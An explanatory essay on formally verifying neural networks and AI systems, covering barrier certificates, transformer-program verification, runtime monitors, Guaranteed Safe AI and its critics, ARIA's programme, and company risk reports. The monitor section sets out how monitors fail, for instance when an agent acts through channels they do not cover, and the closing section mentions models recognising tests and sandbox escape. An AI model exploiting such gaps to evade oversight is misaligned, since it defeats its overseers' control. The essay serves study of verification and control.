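Developers can train a second neural network to act as a barrier certificate or Lyapunov function. Training does not guarantee that the network meets the required conditions, but a verifier can check them afterwards. If the check fails, the verifier can produce a state that violates a condition, and developers can use that state for further training.

The cersyve benchmark contains 12 such certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables. It requires the conditions to hold throughout a bounded state space, not just near a few examples as in the image benchmarks. Three tools settled all 12. Six were valid, and the tools found counterexamples to the other six.

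The Lyapunov benchmark concerns a drone that moves in two dimensions. Each of its 80 problems is to prove or refute that the stability condition holds in a particular ring around the resting point. α,β-CROWN and one other tool proved it in 68 rings and refuted it in 12, while no other tool settled more than nine. The benchmark models the drone with a small ReLU network trained to approximate the real equations of motion, so the proofs apply to that approximation.

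### Verifying programs that resemble transformers

*Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) also uses invariants on a problem that is undecidable in general. It studies C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting. Earlier work suggests that C-RASP can express the tasks that transformers learn well enough to handle inputs longer than those in training.

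For example, a C-RASP program can check whether square brackets are correctly nested. At each position it counts the opening and closing brackets so far. It accepts the text if the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones and the totals are equal at the end.

No algorithm can decide for every C-RASP program whether it accepts any text. Jiang, Hague and colleagues therefore translate each program into Lustre, a language for embedded control software, and give it to an existing verifier, Kind 2. The translation turns each count into a variable that the program updates at every position, and Kind 2 tries to prove by induction that a property holds at every step. It can show, for example, that two programs accept the same texts, with no limit on the length of the texts. The search for a proof might never finish on some programs, but finding and verifying a program took at most 300 seconds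 for each benchmark in the paper.

These proofs do not yet apply to trained transformers. The existing translations into C-RASP work only for certain idealised transformers, so the method instead learns a program from examples of texts to accept and reject. The program may be easier to verify than a transformer trained on the same task, but a proof about the program does not apply to the transformer.

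### Proofs based on how a network works

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained network produces its answers. Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned such explanations into proofs. They trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention layer, to find the largest number in a list. Each list had four numbers from 0 to 63, so there were about 17 million possible lists. The simplest way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on every list.

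A shorter proof uses an explanation of how the network works to cover many lists at once. If the network pays most attention to the largest number and copies it, we can bound how much attention goes to the other numbers and how much that could change the answer. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method, in which a verifier takes the network's weights and an explanation and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The bound is valid even if the explanation is bad, but it will be weaker.

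Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found that a better understanding of the network led to shorter proofs, and that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was "structureless errors", small deviations from the explained mechanism that follow no pattern. A proof has to allow for these deviations combining in the worst possible way, and larger networks would have many more of them. The proofs also concern average accuracy, so a network proved 95% accurate may still give a forbidden answer in the remaining 5% of cases.

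### Stopping a run before a violation

If nobody can prove in advance that a program is safe, another program can monitor it as it runs and halt it just before a step that would break a rule. Fred Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties.

One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program must not send messages after it has read a certain file. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever break this rule. The monitor can enforce the rule without predicting this. It only needs to remember whether the program has read the file and, if it has, block any message the program tries to send.

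For this to work, the monitor must

- see every relevant action before it takes effect;
- be able to tell, from the run so far, whether the next action would break the rule;
- be able to block that action;
- be out of the program's reach, so that the program cannot change or bypass it.

An agent that can send messages through a channel the monitor does not cover fails the first condition. A rule such as "never deceive the user" may fail the second, because whether a message is deceptive can depend on facts the monitor cannot observe. A monitor also cannot enforce a rule that something must eventually happen, since stopping the program does not make it happen. It cannot fully enforce a rule that a program's messages must reveal nothing about a secret, because a single run does not show what the program would have sent if the secret had been different.

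Stopping must also be safe, which it may not be for a moving vehicle. An invariant can give the monitor an alternative to stopping. Suppose a large, unverified network proposes the steering correction u in the earlier example. The monitor accepts the proposal if |x + 0.5u| ≤ 0.9, since the disturbance can then take the vehicle no further than 1. Otherwise it uses the two-neuron controller for that step. The vehicle therefore stays in [−1, 1] forever, whatever the large network proposes.

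This argument assumes the monitor has the exact value of x. If its sensor can be wrong by up to 0.05, the monitor must lower its limit from 0.9 to 0.85. If there is no bound on the sensor's error, the argument does not prove the system safe.

### Proofs written by AI

Finding a certificate has often taken experts a long time. The original proof for seL4, a verified operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C code, took roughly 20 person-years. AI systems are now reducing the human work required. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) describes how dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) applies language models to proofs about seL4.

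Nobody has to trust the AI that writes such a proof, but people still have to check that the theorem is the one they intended.

AI can also write the verification tools. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It came second in the 2026 network competition and settled 3,108 of the 3,373 questions in the main track without a penalty. But when it reports that a network is safe, users have to trust its code, whereas the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem can be checked independently.

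None of this changes the undecidability theorems, which apply to an AI system that searches for proofs as they do to any other algorithm.

Complexity theory sets another limit, even for a single pass through a ReLU network. One bad input is a short proof that a network is unsafe. But because the verification problem is NP-complete, most complexity theorists expect that for some safe networks every proof of safety is far too long to write down, however capable the prover. AI can find short proofs that people have missed, and it can help design systems that have them.

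## Proofs about an AI system in its environment

Whether an AI system's output causes harm depends on the system's surroundings as well as the output. The command "open valve 3" is harmless if the tank behind the valve is empty, but may be dangerous if the tank is full. To prove that a system "causes no serious harm", we therefore need a mathematical model of its surroundings and an exact definition of harm.

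The steering example had both. The equation x′ = x + 0.5u + d described how the vehicle responds, and |x| > 1.5 defined the unsafe states. Suppose ice weakens the steering from 0.5u to 0.05u. A steady disturbance of 0.1 then carries the vehicle from x = 1 past 1.5 in 11 steps. The proof contains no mistake, but its equation no longer describes how the vehicle responds.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed that safety-critical AI systems should come with a quantitative guarantee, produced by three components:

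- a world model, which describes how the AI system's actions affect the world;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which proves that the AI system meets the specification according to the world model, or calculates a bound on the probability that it does not.

In the formal version, a policy π chooses actions based on past observations and actions. The world model m maps a state and an action to a set of probability distributions over what happens next, because sometimes even the probabilities are unknown. The specification ψ gives each pair (π, m) a number from 0 to 1, such as the probability that nobody is harmed. The verifier calculates or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result is in a permitted range.

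Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table gives some of the grades.

| Component | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained black-box simulator | 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | 1: the intuitions of human judges | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
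| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 9: a sound upper bound on the probability of failure |

Strong guarantees require a verifier of grade 8 or above. A grade 6 search would eventually find any violation, but until it does, nobody knows how much is left to check. A grade 8 verifier can also stop early, but it calculates how much it has left unchecked.

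The filtered interpreter that never emits a 0 needs no world model, because its guarantee holds whatever happens outside it. Harm is much harder to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a causal definition, in which an action harms someone if the outcome is worse for them than a default level and a different action would have led to a better outcome. For example, a robot that parks in front of a fire exit harms a person who would otherwise have escaped uninjured. Somebody still has to choose the default. A robot that fails to bring a patient some medicine harms the patient only if the default assumes that the patient would get it. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition only a starting point.

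### A stronger claim

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had already argued that proof is the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence. They wrote that physical, digital and social systems can all be modelled precisely. In their plan, chips would run only programs that carry a proof that they comply with the chip's rules, and DNA synthesisers and drones would also require proofs before acting. They expected that AI would discover useful algorithms and that other tools would turn these into ordinary code, which is easier to verify. The programs in use would therefore generally not be neural networks.

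Tegmark and Omohundro base part of their argument on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof. They conclude that, because even the largest computers have finitely many states, a safety property that has no proof can be violated, and a powerful adversary may find out how. This is right for a finite computer that the axioms describe completely. But the shortest proof may be far too long to write down, so the lack of a known proof does not show that a violation exists.

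The argument also covers only what the axioms describe. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware. A proof about software normally assumes that memory keeps its contents, but in one such attack, Rowhammer, a program accesses one row of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows.

### Where undecidability enters

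World models can be programs in a language that can express any computation, and a realistic model of an agent on the internet also has to include other computers. Suppose an agent's only action is to upload a program to a server, and the server opens a dangerous valve if the program ever finishes. If the model lets the server use unlimited storage, then even with an exact world model, predicting whether the valve opens is the halting problem, as it was for the agent that sends an email when a program finishes.

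Asking for a probability does not solve the problem. Let pₙ be the probability of harm within n steps, and p the probability of harm at any time. A verifier can often calculate p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, which rise towards p, but in general it cannot tell how much further they will rise. In the valve example, pₙ stays at 0 until the program finishes and then jumps to 1.

Dalrymple and colleagues allow verifiers that never finish but keep improving their estimates. A safety guarantee needs an upper bound on p, but over an unlimited time horizon, no algorithm can produce upper bounds that approach p for every system. Each of the three main ways to avoid this difficulty involves a trade-off.

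One way to make the question decidable is to limit the time. If an algorithm can list the finitely many possible outcomes of each step, it can decide whether harm is possible within n steps. This can still take a lot of computation, since ten outcomes per step give 10⁶⁰ possible histories after 60 steps. It also leaves out later harm, such as harm from a program set to start at step n + 1. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying an AI system for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again.

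A backup controller can make proofs that cover only a short period more useful. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) describes a design in which the verifier checks only that, over the next few steps, the main controller cannot take the system outside the region from which the backup can recover. Only the backup, which can be much simpler, then needs a guarantee for unlimited time. This could work for a drone that can always land, but a backup controller cannot retract instructions for making a weapon that an AI system has already published.

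Another way is to over-approximate, using a model that allows everything the real system could do and more. In the valve example, the model could assume that the uploaded program might finish at any moment. The verifier would not have to determine whether the program finishes, but it would reject the agent even if the program actually runs forever. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people similarly, as a set of possible behaviours, all of which the proof must cover. A wider set is more likely to include what people really do, but it leaves the AI system less freedom. For example, if the set includes every way a student might misuse a chemistry lesson, no useful chemistry tutor will pass verification.

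The third way is to bound the probability of harm instead of calculating it exactly. Suppose a function V is never negative, is at least 1 at every bad state, and never rises on average from one step to the next. Then the probability of ever reaching a bad state is at most the value of V at the start. If that value is 0.001, the risk is at most 1 in 1,000 over unlimited time. V is a probabilistic version of a barrier certificate, and as with other certificates, a search for one can fail even when the system is safe.

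This bound assumes that the model is right, but Dalrymple and colleagues also give a simple way to allow for errors. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one step per second and ε equal to one in a million, the guaranteed probability of safety is about 92% for a day but only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ for a year. Guaranteeing 99% for a year would require ε to be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. ε has to be estimated from evidence about the world, because a proof within the model cannot establish it.

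### Can anyone model the world well enough?

In a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification, Andrew Dickson argued that nobody will soon obtain strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats, partly because biology and society have no complete set of rules to reason from. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell with two billion atoms, but a human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus can take years to do its damage. Whether a chatbot's answer becomes disinformation depends on who reads it and what they do with it.

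Dickson's second objection is that precise predictions also need detailed data about the starting conditions. A map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, takes up 1.4 petabytes, and people have checked only a small part of it for errors.

The third objection is that a proof applies to a model, not to the world. Engineers formally verified software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, but they did not prove that the rover would land safely. By one estimate, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails. Dickson also asks how the buyers of a DNA synthesiser could know that their machine matches the one described in the proof.

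Ammann replies that a model does not have to be exact, as long as every statement in it is true. Proving that a temperature stays below 50 degrees does not require the exact temperature or complete data about the system's starting state. Ammann suggests that to show a virus cannot infect people, one could check whether any of its proteins could help it enter a cell by interacting with the proteins on the cell's surface, without simulating the whole body. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, and it covers only one route to harm. Dickson points out that someone could instead use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a harmful sequence into a cell's DNA.

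In a comment on Ammann's essay, Omohundro offers a simpler solution for DNA synthesisers. A biosafety board would approve a list of safe sequences, and the machine would provably refuse all others. The machine would then only have to compare sequences with the list, though nobody could make a new sequence until the board approved it. Omohundro says the proposal was never to judge the safety of sequences automatically. But the 2024 paper, which Omohundro co-wrote, describes an AI system that checks whether the risk from a sequence is below a set limit.

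In another reply to Dickson, Martinez Suñe points out that guaranteed safe AI does not require a failure rate of zero, because the specification can set a limit on the probability of harm.

Proponents also recommend monitoring the system as it runs, to detect errors in the model. On the icy road, the model predicts that a vehicle at x = 1 will move to between 0.5 and 0.7, but the vehicle moves to 1.06. A monitor would detect this after one step and could switch to a backup controller. Monitoring helps only if the error shows up before the damage is done and the backup also works on ice.

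Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, replied to Ammann that the approach is "vaporware" and that monitoring would be pointless if there were really a guarantee. But the guarantee depends on the model being right, and the monitor checks whether it is. Hatfield-Dodds also complains that advocates talk about well-understood, closed domains when arguing that the method is feasible, but about AI in general when arguing that it is important. Ammann accepts some of this, and considers the method suitable for managing electrical grids or supply chains but not for making chatbots safe, because natural language is too open-ended.

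Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, it must be possible to build sufficiently accurate world models. However, the AI system needs only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to rule out every harmful plan. A model accurate enough for the system's planning may therefore not be accurate enough for the proof.

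### Which obstacle comes first?

Even with a device that could answer every halting question, we could not prove that a chatbot never contributes to serious harm, because nobody has a suitable definition of harm or an adequate model of the chatbot's users. For claims like this, the specification and the world model are the first obstacles.

When the rules are known, the first obstacle to verification is the amount of computation it requires. In the spacecraft benchmark described earlier, the equations and the speed limit were exact, but no tool could fully verify the controller. Undecidability is the first obstacle only if the system has unlimited storage and its safety depends on what arbitrary programs do. Even then, a filter or an over-approximation may avoid the problem.

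Undecidability and the amount of computation required can prevent a sound verifier from approving a safe system, while an error in the world model can make it approve an unsafe one. Developers can deal with the first problem by simplifying the system or limiting what it may do, but they need evidence that the world model is right to prevent the second.

### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded this kind of work since 2024. Its Safeguarded AI programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI can be useful under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained that it had dropped a planned project to develop the necessary AI capabilities because it now expected many of them to arrive anyway.

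Ammann, the programme's director, set out its revised plan in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026). International agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient by using AI to produce verified systems. It moved £18 million into tools for writing and checking proofs and will end in late 2027.

The first applications are in cybersecurity, where the rules are much better known than in biology. Cybersecurity also has a precedent in an earlier American programme, in which verified components, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new projects, with £22 million in funding, that will test whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware. Their targets range from code on Android devices to systems for containing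 AI agents.

As AI writes more of the proofs, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people must still check. The programme is therefore also developing tools to help people find hidden assumptions and cases the specification gets wrong.

### How developers argue for safety today

Leading AI companies do not have proofs of this kind for their most capable models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) instead makes claims about likelihood. For example, it describes severe, pervasive and undiscovered misalignment in the company's models as "very unlikely". It bases this partly on experience with earlier models, the training process and alignment tests. The limitations it lists include that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that their capabilities may change suddenly with scale.

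In October, the evaluation group METR reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

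METR had access to much more unpublished information for its second review, on the risks of automating AI research. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies do not make standardised claims that outsiders can clearly verify. Formal verification could make some of these claims more precise. Anthropic's safeguards include sandboxes, which restrict what a model can access. A proof that a sandbox's software gives the model no way out would hold whatever the model's aims, provided the hardware works as the proof assumes. It would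 not cover harm done through channels the sandbox is designed to leave open, for example if the model writes faulty code for its developers.
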